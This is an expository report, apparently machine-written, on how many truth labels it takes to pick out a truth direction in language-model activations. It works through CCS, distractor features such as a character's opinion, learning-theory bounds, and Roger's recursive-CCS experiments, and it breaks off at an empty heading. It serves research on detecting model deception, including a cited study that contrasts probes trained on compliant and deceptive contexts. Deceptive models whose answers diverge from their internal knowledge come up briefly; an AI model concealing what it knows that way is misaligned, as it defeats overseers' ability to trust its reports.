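# How many labels it takes to pick out the truth direction in a language model

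## What truth probes are and why they need labels

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from a language model's internal state as the model processes the statement. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers are an unreliable guide to the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human text can repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to win human raters' approval can make errors that the raters miss. A probe bypasses the written answer, but it can pick up any of the many things that go along with truth in ordinary text instead of truth itself. Whoever builds one therefore needs labels to check it against. A label is the truth value of one statement, known from outside the model.

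### Activations, directions and linear probes

A language model breaks its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at every layer. GPT-J, a language model from 2021, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer; UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering, has 1,024. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is described by a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives the point's position along the direction.

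A linear probe turns that position into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the activations, θ is the direction, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An output near 1 means "true". The probe leaves the model unchanged and takes little computation, which is why *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) treats linear probes as candidate tools for detecting deception. The approach assumes that the model encodes the concept roughly along a straight line in activation space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. The literature review in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) lists syntax, factual knowledge and sentiment among the things linear probes have recovered.

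*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) begins its short history of probing with Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to the truth of statements in language models. Both teams trained with labels. Mass-mean probing, as described in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), is a simple method that uses labels. It subtracts the average activation over false statements from the average over true statements and uses the difference as the direction. Logistic regression, another common method, adjusts a classifier's weights until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible.

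According to Schouten and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes did not generalize to negated statements, even when the training data included negated ones. A labeled probe is also limited by what its labelers know, and nobody can write reliable labels for questions too hard for humans. This second problem led researchers to look for a method that needs no labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

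*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no truth labels. It relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and searches for a direction in the model's activations that fits this rule.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) starts from yes-no questions without answers and completes each one twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. The researcher runs both through the model and records the activations at the last token. These activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". CCS removes the difference in wording by centering. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from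 each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the two groups no longer form separate clusters.

CCS then adjusts θ and b to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" half and p⁻ for its output on the "No" half. The loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

and the method averages it over all pairs. The left-hand term measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, but a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also meets that condition. The right-hand term measures confidence and penalizes the useless probe, because it falls to zero only when one of the two outputs is 0. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". It pays (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 for inconsistency and 0.2² = 0.04 for lack of confidence, 0.05 in total, while the probe that always outputs 0.5 pays 0.25.

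Each half of the pair gives an estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, p⁺ from one and 1 − p⁻ from the other. CCS averages the two estimates, to get 0.85 in the example, and sorts the questions into two groups by whether the average is above or below 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which ranged from movie reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Zero-shot prompting, where the model is asked directly and its more probable answer is taken, averaged 67.2% after a correction for the models' bias toward one answer. These averages leave out T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. A logistic regression probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held much information that CCS did not recover.

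The result drew attention because a method with no labels had beaten the models' own answers. But when Roger (2023) reran the method on UnifiedQA and GPT-J in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, the loss on new questions sometimes exceeded 0.2, which is the loss from answering 0.4 to everything, and the probes often rated both halves of a pair true, or both false. They still tended to give the right half a higher probability, so the averaging step usually produced the correct answer.

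### Features other than truth that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-no feature of the questions can satisfy the consistency rule perfectly. Burns and colleagues had expected few features in a language model, apart from truth, to satisfy it.

If each question comes with the opinion of a character named Alice, one probe could output 1 for the half of the pair that is true, and another for the half that agrees with Alice.

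| Question | Alice's opinion | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Alice probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Are cats mammals? | no | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Exactly one half of each pair is true and exactly one half agrees with Alice, so both probes have a perfect score. The same is true of any feature h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. If a probe outputs h on the "Yes" half and 1 − h on the "No" half, the outputs add up to one and the smaller of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. In the table, only the question about cats is a contested statement, meaning one on which the candidate probes give different answers. A label on either of the arithmetic questions would rule out neither probe.

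A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into yes and no, there is another probe that sorts the questions that way and has exactly the same loss. The new probe replaces both of the original's outputs p with 1 − p wherever the original's answer differs from the desired one. The loss stays the same provided that the confidence term treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula.

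Both theorems establish only that such probes exist. A given one may not be expressible as a linear probe, and training may never find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about the sentiment of movie reviews. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and in a substantial number of the 50 training runs the CCS probe separated banana from shed perfectly. When the prompt instead included a line giving Alice's randomly chosen opinion of the review, the probes predicted her opinion, not the actual sentiment.

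In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples in the prompt showed her as an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. Two other label-free methods did better in this test, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a model further trained to follow instructions, was affected only when the prompt mentioned Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probes may have detected something cruder than an opinion, such as whether the same word appears twice. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer, but CCS had no basis for selecting it.

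In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with the full loss and with each of its two terms alone. On three sets of simple factual statements, the full loss gave 99 to 100% accuracy, the confidence term alone 96 to 100%, and the consistency term alone 64 to 70%. The confidence term pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary most. CCS therefore finds truth when truth is the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair, and otherwise tends to find whatever is more prominent.

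This can happen without anyone planting a distraction. COPA is a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects, and CCS does little better than guessing on it. Schouten and Bloem ranked the consistent directions for COPA and found that the first tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, while the second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

Methods that use no labels (unsupervised elicitation) have since improved. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model generate its own labels by searching for a logically consistent set in which each label was predictable from the others. Training on those labels worked as well as training on correct ones for TruthfulQA and GSM8K. But their method did no better than chance on a task they built to be impossible for any such method, in which the "better" of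 two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a character's agreement to mathematics problems, as Farquhar and colleagues had done with Alice, and most of the methods they tried lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Finding the intended feature, rather than just a consistent one, still requires outside information.

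### The one bit that the loss leaves open

Even a perfect search for the truth direction would not determine which end of it means "true". Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every output p into 1 − p, so the reversed probe calls every true statement false and every false statement true. Its paired outputs still add up to one and are equally confident, so the loss gives both probes the same score. The loss can therefore sort the questions into two groups, but it takes one more bit of information to settle which group is "yes".

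Burns and colleagues chose between the two readings by scoring both against the correct answers of the test set and reporting the higher accuracy, so the missing bit came from test labels. This matters for interpreting the results, because Roger showed that an untrained probe with random weights can never score below 50% if allowed the same choice, and that such probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. One of the original authors replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors.

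Burns and colleagues also sketched a way to settle the sign without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group where the joined statement lands is therefore the false one. This works only if the model represents such combinations properly, and it would not distinguish the Alice probe from a truth probe. If Alice is consistent and rejects one of two statements, she also rejects their combination, so the method would find the correct sign for the Alice direction too.

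A single label gives one bit of information about a probe's orientation, but that bit is unreliable if the probe is imperfect. If a probe in its correct orientation is right on 71% of questions, one label on a random question points to the wrong orientation 29% of the time. The correct orientation can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that 70 of 100 CCS runs reached at least 90% accuracy on generic factual questions with no conversation before them. In longer conversations, the same directions often scored worse than chance on generic questions, so the reversed probe would have done better.

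### Training, choosing and testing

The number of labels needed depends on what they are used for. Labels used to train a probe must determine every weight in θ, which has more than a thousand weights even for UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues trained their logistic regression probes on 600 labeled examples for most datasets.

Researchers can also use labels to choose among candidate directions, which are finished directions that pass the consistency test and so might be the truth direction. The smallest case is settling the sign, where there are two candidates. Roger found more than 20 mutually orthogonal directions with similar accuracy. One candidate might track what humans would judge true, whether or not it is. Choosing among finished probes is already routine elsewhere. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes a method that trains one probe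 for each attention head (a component within a layer) and keeps those with the best accuracy on held-out labels. Canavan and colleagues weighted 128 or 256 ready-made directions by how well each did on a labeled set of easy statements.

Testing the choice also requires labels, and they should be different from the ones used to make it, because a candidate that scored best on a set of labels will look better on that set than it is. Canavan and colleagues tested their methods against known answers, and they warn that such answers would not exist for tasks beyond human ability, so a failure could go unnoticed.

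The table above suggests that the number of labels needed to choose the truth direction depends on which statements are labeled. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied with its instructions scored near zero on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. In the same setting, probes trained on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The compliant contexts gave the probes no way to separate the truth from the answer that the instructions prescribed. The rest of this report is mainly about how many labels it takes to choose the right direction, which statements should be labeled, and whether anyone can supply labels for the statements on which truth and human belief differ.

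## Learning theory: how many labels separate a set of candidates

Suppose that N candidate directions have passed the consistency test, exactly one of them gives the right answer on every statement, and every label is correct. The number of labels needed to find that candidate depends mostly on which statements we label. A handful may be enough if we choose well among the statements the candidates disagree on, but the same candidates can require hundreds or thousands of labels if we pick statements at random.

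### Labels on chosen statements

A contested statement divides the candidates into those that output "true" and those that output "false", and its label rules out one of the two groups. In the best case the groups are always equal in size, so 1,024 candidates shrink to 512, then to 256, and after 10 labels only one remains. Narrowing N candidates to one this way takes log₂ N labels. No method can guarantee success with fewer. For example, nine labels can come out in only 2⁹ = 512 ways, too few to single out one candidate among 1,024.

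In the worst case each label rules out a single candidate, and the search takes N − 1 labels, or 1,023. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, describes an arrangement that forces this, which he calls a star. Suppose the truth direction has 1,023 rivals, each wrong only about its own topic, such as companies or medicine. A label on a medical statement can rule out only the medical rival, so confirming the truth direction takes a label on every topic. Dasgupta proved that no amount of unlabeled data helps here. But because the topics do not overlap, each covers less than 0.1% of all statements on average. If every rival were wrong on at least 2% of statements, a star could include at most 50 of them.

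We can find out how the candidates divide on each statement without labels, by comparing their outputs. A simple rule is to label, at each step, the statement that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. This takes at most about ln N times as many labels as the best possible plan, and finding a plan with a much better guarantee is NP-hard in general. However, a single wrong label on a contested statement permanently eliminates the right candidate, and contested statements may be the ones whose truth people find hardest to settle.

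### Labels on random statements

Now suppose that the labels fall on statements picked at random. Let d be the disagreement rate between the right candidate and a rival, meaning the share of statements on which they give different answers. The rival survives one random label with probability 1 − d, and it survives m of them with probability (1 − d)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−dm). With N − 1 rivals, the chance that at least one survives is at most (N − 1)e^(−dm). Setting this equal to δ, the chance of failure that one is willing to accept, and solving for m gives

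m = ln((N − 1)/δ) / d

where d is the disagreement rate of the closest rival. With d = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 150 labels for two candidates and about 500 for 1,024. For two candidates it is almost exact: it takes 149 random labels to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one contested statement. One label would have been enough if it had gone to a contested statement in the first place.

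| Disagreement rate d | 2 candidates | 1,024 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 50 | 85 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 497 | 841 |
| 0.002 | 1,498 | 4,964 | 8,406 |

The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from two candidates to a million multiplies it by less than six. It also grows as 1/d, where d is the disagreement rate, so halving d doubles the number of labels. When d = 0, no number of labels from that set of statements can separate the candidates. This happens with the Alice probe on questions where Alice is right.

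The disagreement rate d depends on the set of statements as well as on the two candidates. Suppose one statement in 100 is hard, and two candidates disagree on a fifth of the hard statements and on none of the others. Across the whole set d is 0.002, and choosing between the candidates takes about 1,500 random labels. If only hard statements are labeled, d is 0.2 and 15 labels are enough. In this example, labeling only the hard statements reduces the number of labels needed far more than shortening the list of candidates could.

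### When no candidate is perfect

Real probes make mistakes, so one contested label no longer eliminates a candidate, and the natural procedure is to keep the candidate with the best score on m random labels. Let g be the accuracy gap between the best candidate and the next best. For each label, count +1 if the best candidate is right and a given rival is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise. The average of these counts should be at least g, and the rival can win or tie only if the average falls to zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, limits the chance of that to e^(−mg²/2). Allowing for N − 1 rivals, as before, gives

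m = (2/g²) · ln((N − 1)/δ)

For 20 candidates, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives about 1,190 labels. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) derive a similar formula, (2/g²) · ln(2N/δ), for DivDis, a method that trains several disagreeing classifiers and then selects one. Their formula gives 1,337 labels in the same case, slightly more because they bound the error in each candidate's score separately, while the derivation above compares candidates on the same statements. They call this the "required" number of labels, but their proof shows only that this many are enough. The proof also assumes that the labeled statements are chosen at random, although DivDis normally labels the statements on which its classifiers disagree most.

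Part of this label requirement is unavoidable. Suppose a weak probe is right on 55% of statements, and we need to decide which end of it means "true". The two candidates are the probe and its reverse, which are right on 55% and 45% of statements, a gap of 0.1. By the formula, about 600 random labels are enough. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál) quotes a lemma about telling apart two coins with slightly different biases, which implies that no procedure can reach 95% reliability here with 100 labels or fewer.

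When candidates agree on most statements, the formula overestimates the number of labels needed, because only the statements they disagree on affect the comparison. Suppose two candidates differ in accuracy by g = 0.1 and disagree on a fraction d = 0.2 of statements. The better one must be right on 75% of these contested statements. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to them alone gives 2 · (d/g)² · ln(1/δ), or 24 labels. If statements are labeled at random, it takes about 120 labels to include 24 contested ones, which is still far below 600.

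The gap is usually unknown beforehand, but the formula also limits how far the chosen candidate can fall short of the best. With 1,190 labels, the chosen one of 20 candidates is within 10 percentage points of the best, with 95% probability. Choosing among 256 candidates with a margin of 2 points takes about 43,000 labels. Random labeling errors increase the number needed because they narrow the observed gap. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a 10-point gap looks like 9 points, and 1,190 labels become about 1,470. Errors that follow one candidate's answers, as labels based on human belief might, can lead to the wrong choice however many labels there are.

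### When the candidates fill a subspace

The consistency test may leave a continuous range of directions, because mixtures of two directions that pass may also pass. In that case, k independent directions that pass span a k-dimensional subspace with infinitely many candidates. Roger found more than 20 orthogonal directions with similar accuracy, which suggests that k may not be small.

An infinite N does not make the problem hopeless, because two directions that sort the statements identically count as one candidate. Take directions in a plane (k = 2), with the probe's constant b set to zero. Each statement's activations define one line through the origin, and a direction's answer on that statement changes only when the direction crosses that line. With M statements there are M lines, which cut the plane into 2M sectors, so all the directions together sort the statements in at most 2M ways.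 In k dimensions the largest possible number of sortings is

2 · [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, k−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The logarithm of this number grows roughly in proportion to k.

For a set of 10,000 statements, the formula for random labels then gives about 130 labels for k = 2, about 1,390 for k = 20 and about 5,560 for k = 100. With that many labels, there is a 95% probability that every direction still fitting them agrees with the truth direction on at least 90% of the set. Choosing among 20 separate candidates takes only 60 labels when the wrong ones disagree with the truth on at least 10% of statements. Allowing every mixture of those 20 directions therefore raises the number of labels needed more than twentyfold.

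Choosing which statements to label helps here too. Dasgupta cites results for an ideal case in which the data spread evenly in all directions, b is zero and one candidate makes no errors. To bring the error below ε, the number of random labels needed is proportional to k/ε, while the number of chosen labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Halving the error then doubles the number of random labels but adds only a fixed number of chosen ones.

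The advantage of choosing which examples to label can disappear once b is free to vary. Dasgupta's example places the data on a circle and includes candidates that label everything positive except one thin slice. Finding the slice takes about 1/ε labels, even with carefully chosen examples. If positive and negative examples are instead roughly balanced, a few random labels find one of each, and a binary search then locates the boundaries. Truth datasets are usually balanced, so this may be a minor problem for truth probes.

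Dasgupta also shows that the search needs few labels again after adding a few points of a different kind, which every lopsided candidate splits in half. The unlabeled set must be large enough to contain such points. For truth probes, the equivalent would be to write new statements that divide the surviving candidates evenly.

### What unlabeled statements can save

CCS uses unlabeled statements, which are easy to collect, to discard directions before anyone supplies a label. *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Balcan and Blum, 2009) provides a general framework for this kind of procedure. It gives each candidate a "compatibility" score, which measures how well the candidate fits the unlabeled data according to some prior belief. The score must be an average over examples so that it can be estimated from a finite sample. The CCS loss is an average over contrast pairs, so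 it fits the framework, with a low loss meaning high compatibility.

In the simplest case the right candidate is perfectly compatible and makes no errors. Balcan and Blum prove that to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ it is enough to have

(1/ε) · [ln(number of compatible candidates) + ln(2/δ)]

labeled examples, where "compatible" means that a candidate violates the belief on at most a share ε of the data. The number of unlabeled examples follows the same formula with all the candidates counted. Suppose that there are a million to begin with, and that ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. Without the compatibility test, 876 labels are enough. If 1,000 candidates pass the test, the number falls to 530, and if only 10 pass, it falls to 300. The logarithm that made extra candidates cheap also limits the saving from removing them. If the right candidate is itself slightly incompatible, the test must also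 admit others that are about as incompatible, and the unlabeled examples rise to about 91,000.

Unlabeled data can also show which candidates are similar enough to treat as one. If the activations form two well-separated clumps, infinitely many boundaries avoid cutting through a clump, but they sort the data in only four ways: both clumps true, both false, only the first true, or only the second true. For less cleanly separated data, Balcan and Blum use the unlabeled examples to estimate how often candidates disagree. Their procedure keeps the most compatible candidate, deletes all those that nearly always agree with it, and repeats this with the rest. Labels are then needed only to choose among the candidates it kept.

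The largest reduction in their paper is to a single label. It applies to data with two "views" of each example, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links that point to it. The candidates must give the same answer from either view. Most importantly, the two views must be independent given the label, so that once the true label is known, knowing one view gives no further information about the other.

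A feature other than the label cannot pass this test. If a feature is "yes" for 70% of the positive examples and the views are independent, the two answers will conflict on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of those examples. The only consistent candidates are close to the true labeling, its reverse, "always yes" or "always no". If both labels are common, the unlabeled data rule out the two constant candidates, and one label is enough to distinguish the true labeling from its reverse.

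The two halves of a contrast pair violate the independence condition about as badly as two views can, because both contain the same question. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, both also contained Alice's opinion. Once the truth value is fixed, the opinion in one half still predicts the opinion in the other, so the Alice probe passes. Two views with no shared text would come closer to the condition, but the model might still represent what most people believe about the matter for both texts, which would be another common factor besides truth.

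Castelli and Cover showed in the 1990s that, in favorable conditions, a classifier's excess error, meaning its error above the lowest that any classifier could achieve, shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. As *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) explains, they assumed that positive and negative examples come from two different probability distributions, and that enough unlabeled data would reveal both exactly. Labels are then needed only to show which distribution is which. If the two classes are equally common and form bell curves two standard deviations apart, each label multiplies the excess error by roughly 0.61, so ten labels reduce it to less than 1% of its starting size. In ordinary learning, the excess error falls as one over the square root of the number of labels, so dividing it by 10 takes 100 times as many labels.

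Balcan and Blum object that such results assume there is only one natural way to divide the data. Activations can be divided by sentiment, topic or a character's opinion, so this assumption is false for them.

Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, weaken some of the other assumptions. They allow K classes, and the groups learned from unlabeled data need to match the classes only roughly, as long as the right class is the most common one in each group by a clear margin. About K log K labels are then enough to match each group to its class, which is also how many random draws it takes to see each of K equally common groups at least once.

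Activations are likely to form more groups than there are truth values, because each combination of features can produce its own group. Ten independent yes-no features that are each "yes" half the time produce 1,024 combinations, and labeling statements at random would take about 7,700 labels to cover them all. If truth is known to be one of the ten features, there are only 20 candidates, one for each feature and sign, and 12 random labels are enough. This takes far fewer labels because truth is assumed to be one of the features and because the features are independent, so any two disagree on half of all statements. Ruling out features that nearly always go along with truth would take far more labels, because their d is small.

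### The worst-case objection

Ben-David and colleagues argue that unlabeled data cannot guarantee a large reduction in the number of labels needed without strong assumptions about how the labels relate to the data. They compare a learner that knows the distribution of unlabeled data perfectly with one that sees only labeled examples. For placing a threshold on a line, they prove that this knowledge reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of about two.

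Setting b for a fixed direction is a problem of this kind, since each statement has a position along the direction and b determines where "false" ends and "true" begins. To reach an error of 0.02 with 95% probability, 150 labels are enough for a learner without unlabeled data. A learner who knows the distribution needs at most 93, because it can place the threshold between the closest examples labeled false and true so that half of the statements in that gap fall on each side.

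Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that the saving in labels is at most a constant factor for every set of candidates. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* reports that later work confirmed a version of this for finite sets and sets of limited complexity when one candidate makes no errors. But the factor can grow with the size or complexity of the set, and the conjecture fails for some infinitely complex sets. The theorems therefore don't rule out large savings for linear probes with thousands of weights.

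The same survey includes a result by Golovnev and colleagues that is more relevant to truth probes. If any way of sorting the data into yes and no could be the right one, knowing the unlabeled distribution gives essentially no advantage. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem shows that the consistency rule alone eliminates no sorting, so with 1,000 questions all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ remain. Any gain from CCS must therefore come from requiring the probe to be linear and from how the model arranges its activations.

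Unlabeled data can also do harm. Ben-David and colleagues show that if the compatibility test discards every candidate close to the right one, the error cannot fall below a fixed level, no matter how many labels are added. This can happen even when each class forms a single clump. Two bell curves of equal width whose centers are two standard deviations apart add up to a single hump, and the best boundary runs through its densest point. A method that looks for a sparse region will put the boundary elsewhere. In another of their examples, a sparse region exists, but a boundary there has an error of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the best boundary.

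The confidence term in CCS relies on the same assumption that the truth boundary runs through a sparse region, because it penalizes outputs from activations close to the boundary. If a model is unsure about many statements, their activations may lie there. The truth direction would then have a higher loss than a direction for a clear-cut but irrelevant feature, such as the pleasantness that Schouten and Bloem found on COPA, and a strict cutoff on the loss would remove the truth direction.

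### Assumptions that activations may break

Every bound for choosing among candidates compares them only with one another. If all of them are poor, the labels will identify the least bad one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about methods that first generate several classifiers and then select one. A language model may represent truth along different directions for different subjects, or have no reliable representation of it where its own knowledge is poor. In either case no single direction is right, so the bounds that assume a perfect candidate do not apply. The bound with the gap g still applies, but it guarantees only that the chosen direction is nearly as good as the best candidate.

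The formulas for random labels also assume that the labeled statements are drawn independently from the population on which the researcher will use the probe. Truth datasets often consist of many statements built from a few templates, such as "The city of X is in Y". If a researcher labels 500 statements from ten templates, and the candidates disagree only on other kinds of sentence, d is zero on those templates and the 500 labels cannot separate the candidates. Drawing statements at random from a broad mixture of sentence types would avoid this problem.

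A broader version of this problem arises when people can label only easy statements. The formulas then apply only to the disagreement rate on easy statements and don't guarantee accuracy on hard ones. Two candidates that agree on every easy statement could disagree on a third of the hard ones.

The bounds also treat each candidate as a fixed rule. Because a direction can reverse its meaning over a long conversation, labels from isolated statements may select a candidate that fails within the conversation. The bounds apply again if each example is a statement together with its context, but the labeled examples must then cover the contexts in which the probe will run.

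## Counts of the directions that pass the consistency test

The formulas for choosing among N candidates take N as given. For real language models, estimates of N range from two to far more than a million, largely because people have counted different things. When labels are used to choose, directions count as separate candidates only if they sort the statements differently.

### Burns's case for a few remaining bits

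Collin Burns, lead author of the CCS paper, argued that researchers who had applied a method like CCS would need very little outside information to pick out the truth direction. He usually imagined them needing one to three bits, and thought that even ten, enough to pick one perspective out of 1,024, would hardly change the problem.

Burns's argument concerned "GPT-n", a future language model with more knowledge than humans have. A model represents whatever helps it predict text. Truth helps because true text tends to be followed by more true text, and what a human would think of a statement helps too. What a specific person such as Bill Gates would think rarely helps unless the prompt asks for it. Burns therefore expected GPT-n to represent only a small number of truth-like features consistently. Since each of them is logically consistent, researchers could list them all by finding one with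 CCS, then repeatedly searching for another that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with those already found. One of these features would be whether the statement is actually true, and a few bits would identify it. Burns suspected that researchers could get even those bits without labels, by using questions that humans cannot answer. He later put the chance at about 75 to 80% that such a model would represent truth in this way, or that developers could easily make it do so.

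*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that truth is useful for prediction by proposing that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that represents a claim about a faked moon landing as false can raise the probability that the text goes on to call the Earth flat. However, a feature for what conspiracy theorists believe would help with that prediction just as much, so usefulness alone doesn't narrow the candidates to a few.

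An early critic of Burns similarly objected that language models are good at role-play, so they might represent hundreds of viewpoints, from anarchist to theocratic, that disagree in overlapping ways. Still, picking out one of hundreds of separate viewpoints takes only eight or nine bits, which is within the range Burns was prepared to accept.

The number grows much faster if viewpoints can combine. Suppose a model represents groups of claims separately, such as the claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. A direction can add these groups together with either sign on each, and every such sum treats a claim and its negation as opposites, so 300 groups give 2³⁰⁰ directions that pass the test. One commenter on Burns's proposal expected numbers of this size. Another replied that a network has too few parameters to store exponentially many features. Parameters limit how many groups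 the network can store, but not how many sums of those groups pass the test. One label per group fixes that group's sign, so 300 labels are enough to pick out a single direction, but a label on one group gives no information about the other 299.

### Recursive CCS and the 20 bits

Fabien Roger tried Burns's listing procedure in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, using an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. Recursive CCS runs CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Roger ran 20 rounds on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labeled probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

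Accuracy fell only slightly over all 20 rounds when Roger trained on the datasets together. On UnifiedQA, removing the direction found in the first round lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. If a model had two or three truth-like directions and nothing else useful, accuracy would drop sharply after two or three rounds.

Picking one direction out of 20 takes log₂ 20 bits, or about 4.3, which would support Burns's position. Roger argued that it takes at least 20 bits. He had found that combining two of these directions also tends to give a probe with low loss and high accuracy, once its scale and constant are adjusted. Any subset of the 20 might therefore add up to another candidate. Since each direction can be in the subset or out of it, there are 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, and choosing among them takes 20 bits. Roger ran the experiments on combinations with older code and did not include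 them in the post.

The 20-bit figure assumes that the combinations give different answers. Burns replied that he cared how many of the directions were functionally different, and that Roger's results did not show that many were. He guessed that true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, which many boundaries divide in the same way.

The 75% accuracy of Roger's untrained random probes on the easier datasets fits that picture. Finding 20 accurate directions is weak evidence of 20 different features when so many directions carry some information about the answer. Burns doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. Roger also ran ordinary CCS ten times on a single dataset and found roughly the same direction each time, at least where accuracy was high. The cosine similarity between runs (1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones) was large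 for these spaces, where he considered 0.4 already quite high. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. CCS therefore tends to find one direction, and it finds the other 19 only when the constraint rules out the directions already found.

The probes' accuracies limit how much they can disagree, because when two probes give different answers, exactly one is wrong. Probes that are right on 92% and 91% of the same questions disagree on between 1% and 17% of them. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 16%. Roger's numbers could therefore come from near-copies of one classifier or from classifiers whose mistakes barely overlap.

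A commenter suggested combining the 20 probes, which could tell these cases apart. With each probe right 90% of the time, a majority vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 90% of the time if they all made the same errors. Roger expected little improvement, another reader expected some, and neither reported trying it.

### Removing the difference of means

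Another of Roger's experiments seems to point toward a single truth direction. When he removed the component along the difference of means, the direction that mass-mean probing uses, from every activation, the accuracy of both CCS and the labeled probe fell to about 50%. Removing the direction that CCS had found lowered accuracy by only about one point, so CCS had missed a direction that held all the information a linear probe could use. Burns took this as a sign that "there really is just functionally one truth-like feature".

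Several readers objected that the result may be a fact about linear algebra rather than language models. In Roger's toy example, every true statement is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is a perfect probe, and the coordinates are orthogonal. But removing the single direction (1, 1, …, 1) leaves every statement at zero.

Alex Mennen gave the general argument. Suppose that v · x + c gives the exact value of a feature, where x is the vector of activations. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of x, which records how each pair of activations varies together. The reading w · x along another direction w has covariance wᵀΣv with the feature. Removing the direction Σv from the activations leaves only readings for which this covariance is zero, so none of them correlates with the feature. Any feature that a linear probe can read exactly has one such direction, no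 matter how many orthogonal probes can also read it.

The experiment also cannot show that all the probes give the same answers. Suppose the activations contain two numbers per statement, one for truth and one for human belief, each +1 or −1, and that they match on 90% of statements. If half the statements are true, the true ones average (1, 0.8) and the false ones (−1, −0.8). Removing the direction (1, 0.8) gives both groups the same average, so logistic regression can do no better than output a constant. A probe trained on labels would fall to chance, even though the model has two features that disagree on 10% of statements.

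The drop in CCS accuracy is somewhat more informative. In this example, the position along the remaining direction still has the opposite sign to human belief on every statement, so CCS could recover human belief and score 90% against the truth. Roger's CCS probes scored about 50%, which is some evidence that his datasets contained no strong rival of this kind, though CCS may instead have found something unrelated and more prominent.

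### XORs of truth with other features

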